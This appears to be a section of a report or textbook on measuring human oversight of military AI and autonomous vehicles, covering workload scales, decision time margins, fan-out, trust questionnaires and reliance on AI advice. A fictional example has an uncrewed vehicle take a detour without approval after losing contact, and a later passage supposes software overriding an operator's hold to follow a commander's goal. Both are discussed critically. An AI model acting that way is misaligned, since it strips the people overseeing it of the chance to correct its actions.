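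Testers can partly measure shared awareness with SAGAT by freezing an exercise and giving several people the same questions. The operator and the convoy commander might both wrongly believe that Drone 2 will cover the bridge, so testers have to score agreement and accuracy separately. Endsley found that shared awareness, calculated from SAGAT scores, predicted overall team performance. Software can't answer a questionnaire as a person does, but testers can check its logs to see what data it held at the freeze.

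The distributed view fits modern military work better than the picture of a lone operator, since no one person could hold all the information spread across three drones, a convoy and a headquarters. It is less helpful for deciding whether anyone is in control, because a system can contain every relevant fact while the person who has to approve the strike or stop the convoy knows almost none of them. Control requires that someone with the authority to act gets the right facts in time. If Drone 3 needs ten minutes to fly to the bridge, the operator has to learn of the gap by 14:10 for the drone to be there when the convoy arrives.

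## Measuring workload and the time left to decide

An operator who understands both the situation and the AI can still fail to step in because too much is happening at once or because it is too late. Testers measure workload to assess the first problem, and they can assess the second by using subtraction to calculate the time left to decide.

Suppose an operator on the night watch at a naval harbour supervises ten small uncrewed boats and drones. The vehicles' software tracks approaching craft and flags suspicious ones. If a flagged boat keeps coming, one of the uncrewed boats fires at the flagged boat's engine unless the operator presses "hold".

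### Rating workload with NASA-TLX

The standard workload questionnaire is the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Hart and Staveland published in 1988. After the watch, the operator rates six aspects of the work from 0 to 100. The performance scale runs from perfect (0) to failure (100), so a higher rating means more workload on all six scales.

The operator then goes through all 15 possible pairs of aspects and picks the one in each pair that contributed more to the workload. The number of times they pick an aspect is its weight. The harbour operator's answers might look like this:

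| Aspect | Rating | Weight | Weight × rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 4 | 320 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Time pressure | 90 | 5 | 450 |
| Performance | 40 | 2 | 80 |
| Effort | 70 | 3 | 210 |
| Frustration | 50 | 1 | 50 |
| **Total** | | **15** | **1,110** |

$$\text{Workload} = \frac{\sum w_i r_i}{15} = \frac{1110}{15} = 74$$

A plain average of the six ratings would be 57. The weighted score is higher because this operator gave the most weight to time pressure, which also had the highest rating. A designer would learn more from the time pressure row than from the total.

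No workload score marks the point where control fails. A score of 74 is useful for comparing two displays with the same operators, but it can't show whether anyone had time to press "hold". Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026) point out in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload* that the questionnaire also comes too late to help during the watch. And one rating for a whole hour can hide a short crisis. If an operator's workload is 40 for 56 minutes and 100 for the other four, the average is only 44.

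### Spare capacity and signals from the body

Testers can measure workload during the task by giving the operator a second, less important one, such as pressing a pedal whenever a light comes on. If the operator takes 0.6 seconds to respond in a quiet period and 1.4 seconds when three boats approach, the main task has probably used up most of their spare capacity. This works only if the operator puts the main task first, because someone who watches for the light instead of the boats can respond quickly even when the main task is demanding. Radio calls that the operator would have to answer anyway make a more natural second task.

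Sensors can record pupil size and heart rate without giving the operator extra work. Both tend to increase with mental effort, but pupils also widen when the room gets darker, and heart rate also rises with fear or physical exertion.

These measures can give different results. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (Adams, Hamell and Walker, 2023) compares two of them in a field exercise for DARPA's swarm programme in November 2021. Every five seconds, an algorithm estimated the swarm commander's workload from heart rate, breathing, posture, voice and background noise. About every ten minutes, an experimenter also asked the commander for ratings. At 10:43 one morning, the algorithm's estimate was 61, just above the overload line of 60, while the commander's ratings came to 39. At 11:55, the estimate was 45 and the ratings came to 53.

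The physical part of the 10:43 estimate was 63, although the commander was doing nothing strenuous. Adams and colleagues attribute this to stress and fatigue, which affect heart and breathing rates. The noise meter also kept failing, so the team filled the gaps with random values based on the good readings. The commander's virtual reality headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the algorithm used a fixed value for visual workload and couldn't detect sudden increases in how much the commander had to look at.

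Even perfect instruments would sometimes give conflicting results, because they measure different things. An operator who tries harder may keep the same response times while their heart rate rises. Another may start ignoring half the flags, feel much better and answer the rest promptly. This operator's workload scores would improve as their control got worse, so testers also need to record which tasks the operator drops.

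### Calculating the time margin

The time margin is what remains after the operator has done everything needed to intervene:

$$\text{Margin} = T_{\text{available}} - (t_{\text{notice}} + t_{\text{understand}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{act}})$$

Suppose the harbour software allows 40 seconds between flagging a boat and firing. The operator takes 6 seconds to notice the flag, 18 to check the camera and the list of expected boats, 7 to decide and 3 to press "hold". That totals 34 seconds, leaving a margin of 6. If the operator spends the first 10 seconds dealing with another drone, the margin is −4 seconds and the software fires before the operator can press "hold".

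If an upgrade lets the boat fire after 20 seconds, the margin is −14 seconds even on a quiet night. The operator is still formally in charge, with a working "hold" button and the authority to stop the shot, but has no time to affect the decision. The log will show that the operator raised no objection. By the same calculation, the command-post operator who had 30 seconds for each four-minute check had a margin of −3.5 minutes.

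The consequences of a negative margin depend on what the system does when nobody answers. If the boat needs approval before it fires, an intruder may get through. If it fires unless somebody objects, nobody controls the shot. A navy might accept this during a missile attack, but it should not then count the objection button as evidence of human control.

Typical response times overstate the time operators have to spare. In *Eyes on the Mission*, Jei, Demir and Sasangohar (2026) timed 25 military students as they returned to a simulated drone mission after an interruption. Without help from the software, their median time to a first decision was 4 seconds when only one action made sense and 11 seconds when they had several options. A system that allowed 11 seconds for the harder decisions would have been too fast for about half of them. The middle half of the times for the harder decisions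 spanned 16 seconds. Because response times can't be negative, at least a quarter of those decisions must have taken 16 seconds or more.

Delayed data further reduces the time left to decide. One of the DARPA swarm commanders recalled sending out vehicles when the position reports were at least half a minute late, and said, "We were flying blind." A 30-second delay would leave the harbour operator with 10 of the original 40 seconds.

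### How many vehicles one person can supervise

The time an operator needs also limits how many vehicles they can look after. Researchers call this number fan-out and estimate it from two times. Neglect time (*NT*) is how long a vehicle can work alone before its performance becomes unacceptable. Interaction time (*IT*) is how long the operator needs to put it back on track. While one vehicle works alone, the operator can attend to *NT/IT* others, so the total including the first is

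$$N = \frac{NT}{IT} + 1$$

If each vehicle can work alone for 90 seconds and then needs 10 seconds of attention, one person can supervise 90/10 + 1 = 10 vehicles. If the operator also has to wait 5 seconds for the video to load at the start of each interaction, the interaction takes 15 seconds and the number falls to 90/15 + 1 = 7.

This is an upper limit, because it assumes that the vehicles need help one after another and that the operator does nothing else. If fog blinds all ten at once, the last waits 90 seconds for help. If each needs help within 30 seconds, the operator can help only three in time. Jamming would have a similar effect, so the formula is least reliable during an attack.

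The vehicle limit also depends on what counts as unacceptable. A harbour boat may be able to patrol for 90 seconds without hitting anything, but it can flag a fishing boat and shoot at it within 40 seconds. Using 40 seconds as the neglect time reduces the limit from ten vehicles to five.

Hunt and colleagues say that the limit varies too much with the task, the controls and the swarm's behaviour for a universal number to be practical. Their experiments suggest it may also depend on what the operator has just been doing. They showed 34 people seven-second clips of simulated drones in which one drone disappeared. After each clip, the participants named the missing drone's colour and rated their workload from 1 to 7.

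In a study of drone swarms, workload tended to stay higher when the swarm shrank by two drones than when its size had not changed. When the swarm grew by two, workload was the same or lower. This pattern did not appear with changes of eight or more drones, but increases of eight made people less accurate. The participants were online volunteers who only had to watch, so the results don't show how many drones a trained operator could direct. They do give testers a reason to vary the number of vehicles during a trial.

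### Seventeen vehicles in Australia

At the Autonomous Warrior exercise in Australia in November 2018, one operator managed 17 uncrewed vehicles. *Autonomy Strategic Challenge Achievements at Autonomous Warrior 2018* (Pongracic, Bhaskara and colleagues, 2019) reports that six were real, including air, sea and ground vehicles. By the formula, if each interaction took 10 seconds, each vehicle would have to work alone for at least 160 seconds.

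The software kept interactions short by letting the operator call a "play", as in American football. For example, the operator might choose "inspect a point", and the software would suggest a vehicle and a plan. But the designers had to think of each play beforehand. Gaetjens, Devitt and Shanahan (2022) ask in *Case Study* whether an operator should answer for a bad outcome if they could see a better option that the system did not offer.

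In six live trials, someone experienced with the system operated it while seven military experts watched and rated it. The experts operated it themselves in seven simulated trials, each an hour long with 35 tasks. On average, operators completed over 92% of the mission. They took about 100 seconds to respond to intruders and 69 seconds to answer a commander's questions, and over 95% of their answers were correct.

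The results do not include how much time the operators had, so we cannot tell whether the margin was positive. In 100 seconds, a boat travelling at 30 knots covers about a mile. The operator might have enough time if the boat is first seen five miles out, but not if it comes around a headland half a mile away. Pongracic and colleagues rated workload as acceptable "with some shedding of lower value tasks". Without knowing which tasks the operators dropped, it is hard to tell how much of the workload they were managing. The team also listed the accuracy of weapon engagements among its measures but gave no figure for it.

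Gaetjens and colleagues calculate that one such operator could replace at least 68 people, because a single uncrewed vehicle usually needs a team of about four. The estimate applies the staffing of real vehicles to a mostly simulated fleet. They also say the software was a research system never meant for deployment.

### A hundred robots in Tennessee and Kentucky

In the DARPA trials at Fort Campbell, commanders used virtual reality to direct ground robots and drones around a mock town. One commander had 91 real vehicles. The team later added 30 simulated ones, and the commander sent out 103 different vehicles. Adams and colleagues conclude that one person can supervise a swarm of 100 robots.

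Their sensors classified 377 of 12,181 workload estimates as overload, or 3.1%. The rate was 16% during the 35 minutes when the visitors were watching and the work was hardest, compared with 5% for the rest of that shift. The longest overload in the exercise lasted four minutes and 15 seconds, as a commander tried to issue orders while the system was malfunctioning. In that time, the harbour operator could miss six 40-second chances to stop a shot.

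The study had only two commanders, and both had helped develop the system. Other people swapped batteries, kept the launch area safe and told the commander which plans and tactics to use. The robots recognised "hostiles" and "non-combatants" by reading printed codes, so the commander never had to judge from a blurry image whether someone was armed. The system did not show live video. Adams and colleagues expect even a few video feeds to increase workload, and say that mistakes by real recognition software might too.

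The trials showed that one trained person could keep a large swarm busy. They did not measure whether that person could tell when a particular robot was about to do something wrong. One commander felt "red lined" when the automatic assignment of vehicles became unreliable and they had to pick robots individually, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew. A commander who wanted to correct individual robots would often have to pick them one at a time like this, which is slower.

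The term "one operator" can also misdescribe a larger team. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) describes a team in the same programme with five roles, including a swarm commander, a swarm operator and an engineer who looked after the swarm's health. When Adams's two commanders shared the final shift, one said it lowered their workload and the other said it raised theirs, partly because they had to keep telling each other what they were doing. Van Miltenburg, Martin and colleagues argue in *Team Metrics* (2024) for measuring coordination and readiness across the whole team of people and machines.

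### Software that responds to an overloaded operator

Designers can try to improve the margin by helping operators notice things sooner. In Jei and colleagues' experiment, each participant had to get a convoy safely through hostile territory while three simulated operators flew drones. An eye tracker checked whether the participant had noticed important changes, such as the loss of a drone. If the participant had not noticed a change within three seconds, the software displayed a message, a change of colour or a blinking box.

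Each participant completed one mission with these cues and one without. The researchers scored each mission on the convoy's condition (50%), completion time (35%) and reports of late strikes (15%). Overall, scores were better with the cues (p = 0.013), but only people who did the unaided mission first showed a clear improvement. Those who started with the cues did about equally well in both missions.

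Practice could explain this pattern. If the cues add five points and practice adds another five, people who start without cues gain ten points in their second mission. People who start with cues gain five from practice but lose five when the cues disappear, so their scores stay the same. Alternatively, the cues may only help people who already know the task. Jei and colleagues suggest testing separate groups with and without the cues to rule out learning effects.

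The cues did not significantly speed up the first decision after an interruption, and pupil size did not differ significantly either. The higher scores are encouraging, but they do not show that the cues gave anyone more time to spare at those moments.

*Platform Environment and Cognitive Load as a Cognitive Vulnerability* (Conklin, Gao and North, 2026) proposes that software should send operators fewer alerts when they are busy. Its example is a submarine technician who helps track other vessels and plan the use of weapons while monitoring a network of nearly a thousand devices for cyberattacks. An AI system investigates anomalies and writes out its reasoning for the technician to review. According to figures the paper cites from the company Vectra AI, security teams on land receive an average of 4,484 alerts a day, cannot deal with 67% of them and consider 83% false. If the teams skipped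 alerts at random, they would miss about 510 real ones a day.

Body sensors can estimate workload with over 90% accuracy in the laboratory, but Conklin and colleagues consider them impractical on a submarine. Their design instead uses data the submarine already records. It rates workload as high if the crew is tracking more than 15 contacts, has manoeuvred at least three times in the past hour or has detected a torpedo. It separately estimates exposure to cyberattack, which rises when the submarine communicates with the outside world.

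The software then chooses how much the technician must check. It can handle an alert itself and log it, ask the technician to check the riskiest step in the AI's reasoning, request a full review or, if communications allow, send the case to experts on shore. It holds back minor alerts when workload is high and is more likely to involve a person when exposure is high.

Conklin and colleagues have not run an experiment, and they call the link between these data and human performance a hypothesis. The thresholds are also provisional. The estimate covers the whole room, so it could not distinguish a rested technician from an exhausted one. By filtering alerts, the software also determines what the person oversees. To limit this risk, the design keeps every hidden case for later audit and regularly requires a human review. An audit can catch a bad filter, but it may come too late to stop an attack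 that the filter missed. Gaetjens and colleagues raise a related question about the accountability of operators who decide under stress after the software has shown them less information.

### When too little happens

People can be slow to notice problems, or miss them, even when their workload is low. In Mackworth's experiments in the 1940s, people watched a clock-like dial for rare double jumps of the hand, and they missed more of them after the first half-hour. A harbour operator who sees one dangerous error a month has a similar job. They may rate their workload as low on the NASA-TLX and still take 40 seconds to notice a flag that they would have noticed in six at the start of the shift.

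The trials with many vehicles reveal little about loss of vigilance. Operators in the simulated Autonomous Warrior trials had a new task about every 1.7 minutes. The DARPA sensors recorded no underload, although the fixed value for visual workload made a very low score less likely. To measure loss of vigilance, a tester would have to run a long, mostly uneventful watch, plant a few errors at unpredictable times and compare response times early and late in the watch.

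Giving the operator more vehicles may prevent boredom, but it leaves less time for each. Planted cases, like the required reviews in Conklin and colleagues' design, keep people practising without adding real dangers. Varying the workload may also help. Hunt and colleagues cite a drone-control study in which operators performed better when their workload alternated between low and high than when it stayed constant. The busy periods must still leave a positive margin, because even an alert operator needs enough time to decide.

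### Supervision at machine speed

Critics of human supervision argue that better displays and training cannot solve the basic problem, which is lack of time. If a ship's crew detects a missile 10 kilometres away travelling at 700 metres a second, it will hit the ship in 14 seconds. The harbour operator's 34-second check would finish too late, and an opponent who removed the human check would act sooner. The summary of a NATO STO symposium on information warfare refers to human factors becoming "the first victim of speed (again)".

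Supervising many vehicles creates a similar difficulty. An operator who gives each of 100 vehicles 10 seconds of attention in turn must leave each one alone for 990 seconds, or more than 16 minutes, and so is no longer supervising individual decisions.

One response is prior control, in which people set limits before the system acts. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2023 proposal by Devitt for "advance control directives", which would specify what an autonomous system may do in a range of scenarios. The proposal was inspired by advance care directives in medicine. Crews already set simple limits of this kind for naval guns such as Phalanx.

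With prior control, people give up judgement at the moment of action, and some of the workload moves to the planners. If planners consider five conditions, such as weather and civilian traffic, with three settings each, there are 243 combinations. Checking them all at four minutes each would take over 16 hours, so planners will check only a sample.

Hepworth and colleagues instead propose replacing meaningful human control with "meaningful human command". They base the idea on mission command, the military practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and why but letting them work out how. A human commander would give a machine a goal, limits on its authority and instructions about when to report back. The machine could then adapt to events that planners had not listed, without waiting for approval of each action.

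In their fictional example, an uncrewed vehicle is carrying a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to favour concealment over speed and to report with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour would add 7%. The vehicle sends a message, but it does not get through, so the vehicle takes the detour without a reply. The commander learns of the detour partway through and approves it.

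Hepworth and colleagues present this as the kind of initiative a commander would want from a human subordinate. The decision was probably right, but the commander had asked to hear about this sort of change, and the vehicle committed itself before they could respond. A 7% detour is minor, but an armed vehicle that relaxed a limit on its targets after losing contact could kill the wrong people. The proposal would be safer if commanders could mark some limits as absolute, though some missions would then fail when contact was lost.

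Meaningful human command also gives up some predictability. Hepworth and colleagues say it may be impossible to predict the machine's every action, so they aim to shape its decisions through constraints, preferences and training with its human team. The approach therefore depends heavily on testing whether the machine interprets orders as commanders intend. Their example assumes the vehicle has already passed such tests.

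Command still imposes a workload on the commander. In the example, the commander has to compare three routes during a battle on measures such as travel time, risk of detection and energy use, then adjust the settings and give the order. Hepworth and colleagues do not estimate how long this takes. If it takes three minutes and the vehicle has to leave in two, the commander also has a negative margin.

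## Measuring trust with questionnaires

An operator with only seconds for each decision has to accept some of the AI's output unchecked, and trust influences which output they accept. Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires that ask people to rate statements about the system. *To Trust or Distrust AI* (Scharowski, Perrig et al., 2025) cites an estimate that 89% of publications measuring trust in AI use questionnaires.

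### Why the aim is not high trust

The US Defense Department's responsible AI strategy has a tenet called "warfighter trust" (Mezzacappa et al., 2025). High trust in a poor system is dangerous, but a program office could read the tenet as an instruction to raise trust. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives the example of the cruise ship Royal Majesty, which drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its automated navigation system malfunctioned and the crew didn't intervene. Too little trust is also a problem, as when some paper mill operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of their benefit.

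Lee and See treat trust as an attitude and describe three ways it can fit or fail to fit a system. Suppose an artillery battery uses software that finds and labels vehicles in drone video, and an operator decides which labels to check before passing them to the guns.

- **Calibration**, the match between trust and performance, can fail in two directions. Trust that exceeds the software's ability is overtrust, and trust that falls short of it is distrust.
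- **Resolution** is how much trust changes when ability changes. An operator who trusts the labels almost equally in sunshine and in a dust storm has poor resolution.
- **Specificity** is whether trust attaches to the right function and the right moment. The software may be good at finding vehicles but bad at telling a tank from a self-propelled gun, so the operator should trust the two functions differently. Trust should also fall when jamming starts, not at the debrief afterwards.

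### A good average that hides overtrust

Testers can't compare a trust rating directly with a success rate, because a 5 on a seven-point scale might mean 70% to one operator and 90% to another. So suppose the tester also asks the operator how many labels out of 100 they expect to be right in each condition, then counts how many are:

| Condition | Trust rating (1–7) | Labels expected to be right | Labels actually right | Gap |
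|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 5.5 | 85 | 96 | −11 |
| Dust | 5.1 | 75 | 80 | −5 |
| Night | 5.2 | 76 | 84 | −8 |
| Jamming | 5.2 | 76 | 52 | +24 |
| **Average** | **5.25** | **78** | **78** | **0** |

This operator's trust looks perfect on average because they trust the labels too much under jamming, which breaks up the video, and too little in clear weather. Under jamming they expect 12 errors in every 50 labels and get 24. In clear weather they expect 15 in every 100 and get four, so they probably waste time checking labels that are nearly always right.

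The gaps cancel out because some are positive and others negative. Averaging their sizes without the signs avoids this:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i |e_i - s_i| = \frac{11 + 5 + 8 + 24}{4} = 12$$

Here *e* is the expected number of correct labels and *s* the actual number. Resolution is also poor, because the operator's expectation varies by only 10 points across the four conditions while the software's success varies by 44. On a best-fit line, expectation falls by about 1.5 points for every 10-point fall in success.

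The average also depends on the mix of conditions. If the enemy jams 70% of flights and the rest fall evenly across the other three conditions, the software gets 62% of labels right while the operator expects 77%. A trial with little jamming would miss most of this overtrust, so testers need separate results for each condition, which some test guidance already requires.

### The Jian scale and its bias

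The most widely used trust questionnaire is a 12-item scale that Jian, Bisantz and Drury published in 2000. *Foundations for an Empirically Determined Scale of Trust in Automated Systems* (Jian, Bisantz and colleagues, 1998) describes how they built it for the US Air Force. They wanted to base it on what people mean by trust rather than on a theory.

Seven graduate students of linguistics or English described trust and judged 138 words, which helped the team settle on a list of 96. Then 120 students rated how closely each word related to trust or distrust. Finally, 30 people compared all 435 pairs of the 30 most relevant words. Ten of them did this with automated systems in mind, and the team turned the resulting clusters of similar words into 12 statements.

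Five statements express distrust, for example that the system is deceptive or that the operator is wary of it. Seven express trust, for example that the system is reliable or has integrity. The operator rates each from 1 (not at all) to 7 (extremely). To get a single score, the tester reverses the distrust ratings and averages all 12:

$$\text{Trust} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{5}(8 - r_i) + \sum_{i=6}^{12} r_i}{12}$$

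Jian and colleagues combined the two groups because the more strongly people linked a word to trust, the less they linked it to distrust (a correlation of about −0.95). But this correlation is between the meanings of words, so it doesn't show that an operator who trusts a particular system feels no distrust of it. The artillery operator may find the software reliable and still be wary, because a rare error could kill friendly troops.

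Scharowski and colleagues tested the single score on 1,485 people. Each watched one video of an AI behaving well and one of an AI behaving badly. In the videos of bad behaviour, either a car seemed not to slow down for a pedestrian or a chatbot gave wrong answers, such as that 50 is bigger than 5,000. The single-score model fitted the ratings poorly. Separate scores for trust and distrust fitted better, though one index of misfit was still 0.103, well above the target of 0.06. Both scores differed clearly between good and bad behaviour.

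A single trust score can hide important differences between operators. Suppose one operator answers 4 to everything, and another averages 5.0 on the trust items and 5.4 on the distrust items. Both score 4.0 overall, but the first may have no opinion, while the second has strong and conflicting ones.

*Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* (2025), another validation of the scale, also finds two factors but warns that they might only reflect how people respond to negatively worded items. It concludes that the full scale is valid for AI. Testers can report a score for each factor from the same answers and combine them later, so they don't have to settle this dispute.

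Gutzwiller, Chiou and colleagues (2019), in *Positive bias in the 'Trust in Automated Systems Survey'*, found that answers to the original version of the scale skew towards positive ratings. They counted at least 100 reports that had used it unaltered. The order of the items may contribute, since all the distrust items come first. The scale also has more trust items than distrust items, which has a small effect. Someone who answers 6 to every statement without reading it scores 4.3, slightly above the midpoint of 4.

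If the bias raises every score by about the same amount, testers can still compare scores for dust and jamming, but they can't treat a score above the midpoint as proof that operators trust the system. Shuffling the items might reduce the bias, but changing a questionnaire can also weaken the evidence that it works. *Systematic Review of the Use and Modification* (2025) examines how often researchers alter this scale. Even the original scale gets a rating of only 46% for its development in the HRI Scale Database's expert review, *Trust in Automation* (2025), partly because Jian and colleagues never defined trust.

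Twelve items take too long to answer repeatedly during a mission, so *Measuring trust in artificial intelligence* also offers a three-item version. People rate whether they are confident in the AI, find it reliable and can trust it. In two online studies, a total of 362 people read descriptions of an AI assistant. Their scores on the short version distinguished good systems from bad ones and predicted whether they intended to follow the AI's advice, but neither study measured what they did. All three items come from the trust half of the scale, so the short version would miss the wariness of the operator who scored 5.4 on distrust.

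### TOAST, a scale for defence testing

The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that advises the Pentagon, developed the Trust of Automated Systems Test (TOAST). Its developers saw a problem with older scales, which attribute human motives to simple machines. Operators disliked such questions, which made the data worse. A gunner, for example, might not know how to rate the integrity of a tracking algorithm.

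TOAST has nine items, each rated from 1 to 7. Four cover the operator's understanding of what the system should do, what it can and can't do, and how it carries out its tasks. The other five cover the system's performance, such as whether it behaves consistently, helps the operator reach their goals and rarely surprises them. Wojton, Porter and colleagues (2020) tested the scale on military-affiliated and civilian samples. In both, the items formed these two groups, and the scores predicted answers to questionnaires on related subjects.

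Separate scores help testers choose a remedy. A high performance score with a low understanding score suggests that operators like the results but need training on the system's limits. But the understanding score measures only what operators think they know. The artillery operator could sincerely claim to understand the software's limitations and still expect 76 correct labels under jamming. As with self-ratings of situation awareness, testers need to compare the score with the operator's predictions.

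Porter and Fealing (2022), in *Predicting Trust in Automated Systems*, tried TOAST on 294 people recruited online. They sorted bullets from empty casings and could leave decisions to an automated helper that was right either 90% or 60% of the time. Their TOAST scores fell, as they should, after they used the 60% helper, but scores at the end had almost no correlation with a measure of reliance (*r* = −0.03).

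That result is weaker evidence against TOAST than it seems, because trust was measured by how much people's use of the helper changed as the penalty for errors rose. Someone who always used the helper and someone who never did would both show no change, though they presumably trusted it to very different degrees. A fairer test would compare TOAST scores with how often people used the helper at each penalty.

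### How trust changes with experience

Before operators have used a system, their trust in it depends on their experience with similar systems, what colleagues say about it, and their general tendency to trust machines. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) reports a simulator study of 17 US Army aviators. Those with a stronger tendency to trust automation gave higher trust ratings after using it.

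Screening out trusting people as gullible would be a mistake. Lee and See suggest that such people may be better at adjusting their trust to the system. They cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency scale detected 53% of the automation's failures, compared with 19% for low scorers.

In Porter and Fealing's experiment, people settled into a stable pattern of reliance on the helper after about 15 trials on average, but 43% kept the same pattern from beginning to end. For that 43%, practice did not correct a wrong first guess about the helper.

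Errors tend to damage trust in machines more than trust in people, as Madhavan and Wiegmann reported in 2007, and recovery can be slow. Suppose, in a simple model, that an operator expects 80% of labels to be right. Each correct label closes 5% of the gap between the operator's expectation and 100%, while each error cuts the expectation by a fifth. One error reduces it to 64%, and the operator needs 12 correct labels in a row to get back to 80%. If the software is right 90% of the time, the operator's expectation will eventually average about 69%, so they will distrust a good system even though they have seen all its results.

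Real people also react to more than whether the machine was right. In *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021), 75 people did 40 trials of a memory task with an automated adviser and rated their trust after each one. When adjusting their trust, they judged the advice partly by how things turned out (outcome bias), and their own performance influenced how they judged the machine's (a contrast effect). An operator who corrects a bad label in time might therefore lose less trust in the system than the error deserves.

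Loss of choice may reduce trust too. When Porter and Fealing's participants had to hand over decisions in groups of four, TOAST scores fell even among those with the 90% helper. The researchers suggest that people may have disliked being unable to change their minds after each decision. Penalties for errors were also higher in that part of the experiment, so it is unclear which change lowered the scores.

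Software updates are a harder problem because the operator's trust carries over while the evidence for it goes out of date. Suppose an update lowers the artillery software's success at night from 84% to 60%. An operator who learns whether each of the next ten night labels was correct still has a 17% chance of seeing two errors or fewer, which would be normal for the old version. In combat, the operator may never learn what a distant vehicle was, so a wrong label may not change their trust. After an update, testers should therefore measure success and trust again in every condition and tell operators where performance has worsened.

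There is little direct evidence on how updates affect trust. *The More You Know* (Kraus et al., 2019), which measured drivers' trust repeatedly in simulators, describes research on the psychology of calibration as scarce. The aviation experiment by Ranes and colleagues comes fairly close to simulating an update, since the automation was 70% reliable in some trials and 90% reliable in others. The aviators used it about equally in both, but each trial lasted only five minutes, which gave them little time to notice the difference.

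### What a trust score may really measure

A high trust score can partly reflect how much people like a system. Lee and See describe research in which people with dominant personalities tended to prefer software that used phrases like "You should definitely do this", while submissive people preferred gentler suggestions, even though the wording had nothing to do with accuracy. Scharowski and colleagues found that people with more positive emotions gave higher trust ratings. A chatbot with a pleasant manner could therefore get a higher trust score than a blunt one that makes fewer mistakes.

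People also confuse trust, which is the operator's attitude, with trustworthiness, which is a property of the system. If a contractor reports that operators rated their trust in the software at 6 out of 7 on average, that is evidence about the operators, and only the software's success rates show whether their trust was justified.

Trust also does not determine whether operators use a system. Lee and See note that operators may trust a system but lack the time to switch it on, or decide it is too much trouble. Others don't trust a system but use it because a commander has ordered them to. A junior operator also has a reason to rate software generously if the commander who introduced it will read the answers, so testers should keep the answers anonymous.

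In the study by Ranes and colleagues, trust ratings didn't predict how long aviators used the automation. Task type and workload had more influence on when they used it. With only 17 participants, the study could have missed a moderate effect of trust, but its results are a good reason to record behaviour alongside ratings.

General questionnaires may also miss what is specific to trusting a weapon in battle. Mezzacappa and colleagues argue this about scales such as Jian's and TOAST, and they have developed items for soldiers. The artillery operator might trust a label enough to put it on a map but not enough to fire at the labelled object. A question about "the system" in general would not distinguish these two levels of trust.

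### Is the operator an information processor?

Chiou and Jessica Lee criticise the usual approach to trust for treating the operator as an information processor with limited capacity. Researchers who take this approach try to improve trust by giving the operator the right information at the right time. Chiou and Jessica Lee agree that operators need good information, but argue that complex work often requires judgement when information is missing or people's goals conflict. Too much information can also exhaust operators, who may then leave the work to the machine and stop feeling responsible for it.

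They propose a relational view, in which researchers study the person and the machine as a pair and examine how each responds to the other over time. This view builds on Chiou and John Lee's *Trusting Automation* (2023). John Lee also wrote the 2004 account with See, so part of the criticism comes from someone who helped found the older approach.

To make the idea testable, Chiou and Jessica Lee are developing a measure of "responsivity", a machine's ability to anticipate what people need and respond usefully in a particular situation. It has five criteria, which might apply to the artillery software as follows:

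| Criterion | What a tester might look for |
|---|---|
| Ability | The software says promptly when the video is too poor to name a vehicle |
| Human-centred | It notices that the operator has missed an important warning and repeats it |
| Collaboration | Both the operator and the software have clear tasks |
| Contextualisation | It detects that jamming has started and recognises the effect on its own labels |
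| Prioritisation | It puts shared goals, such as the commander's, ahead of the operator's conflicting ones |

A tester using these criteria would probably find the problem with jamming, which a general question about trust could miss. Prioritisation is more troubling for human control. Suppose the commander wants targets quickly and the operator wants to wait because a vehicle might be an ambulance. If the software follows the commander's preference and sends the label to the guns, it follows the shared goal by overriding the person best placed to prevent a mistake. It would be safer for the software to report the conflict to both of them and wait.

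The older approach is still useful alongside the relational view, because the information this operator needs most is that only 52% of labels are right under jamming.

Early results for the new responsivity measure are limited. *Validating Contextual Trust Assessment Instrument AI Enabled Systems Using MASTOPIA Testbed* (Jessica Lee, 2025) reports that pilot participants gave higher scores to a more responsive system, and that tying questions to a specific task made the answers easier to interpret. But some participants seem to have copied and pasted their responses. The team is now studying how the scores relate to people's behaviour. Until it has those results, the measure, like the three-item trust scale, lacks evidence of that link.

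## Measuring what operators do with AI advice

Trust ratings do not reliably show what operators will do, so researchers also record people's decisions before and after the AI's advice appears.

### Deciding twice

Suppose an image analyst has to say whether each of 200 satellite photographs shows a missile launcher. Half of them do, and the tester knows which. For each photograph, the analyst answers "launcher" or "no launcher", sees the software's label, and then keeps or changes the first answer.

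The tester needs the analysts' answer from before they see the software's label. If analysts saw the label straight away and made the same mistake as the software, the tester couldn't tell whether the label caused the mistake or they would have made it anyway.

This analyst gets 160 photographs right at first, and the software labels 144 correctly:

| First answer | Software's label | Photographs | Analyst switches | Analyst stays |
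|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 120 | 0 | 120 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 | 16 |
| Wrong | Right | 24 | 16 | 8 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 26 | 14 |

When the software agrees with the analyst, there is nothing to accept or reject, so only the 64 disagreements say much about reliance. They give two rates:

$$\text{Accepting correct advice after an error} = \frac{16}{24} \approx 67\%$$

$$\text{Rejecting wrong advice after a correct answer} = \frac{14}{40} = 35\%$$

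An analyst who always follows the software scores 100% and 0%, one who never follows it scores 0% and 100%, and one who tosses a coin at every disagreement would average 50% and 50%. Each pair adds up to 100% because none of these analysts switches more often when the software is right than when it is wrong. The analyst in the table totals 102%, which is barely better. They corrected 16 mistakes but changed 26 correct answers to wrong ones, and finished with 150 right, ten fewer than they got alone.

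Reporting that the analyst "accepted 66% of the advice they disagreed with" would be accurate, but the figure combines the 16 useful switches with the 26 harmful ones.

### Finding more targets by calling more things targets

The same analyst could truthfully say that the software helped them find launchers, since they found 90 of the 100 with it, up from 80 alone. However, they also saw launchers in 40 of the 100 photographs that had none, up from 20.

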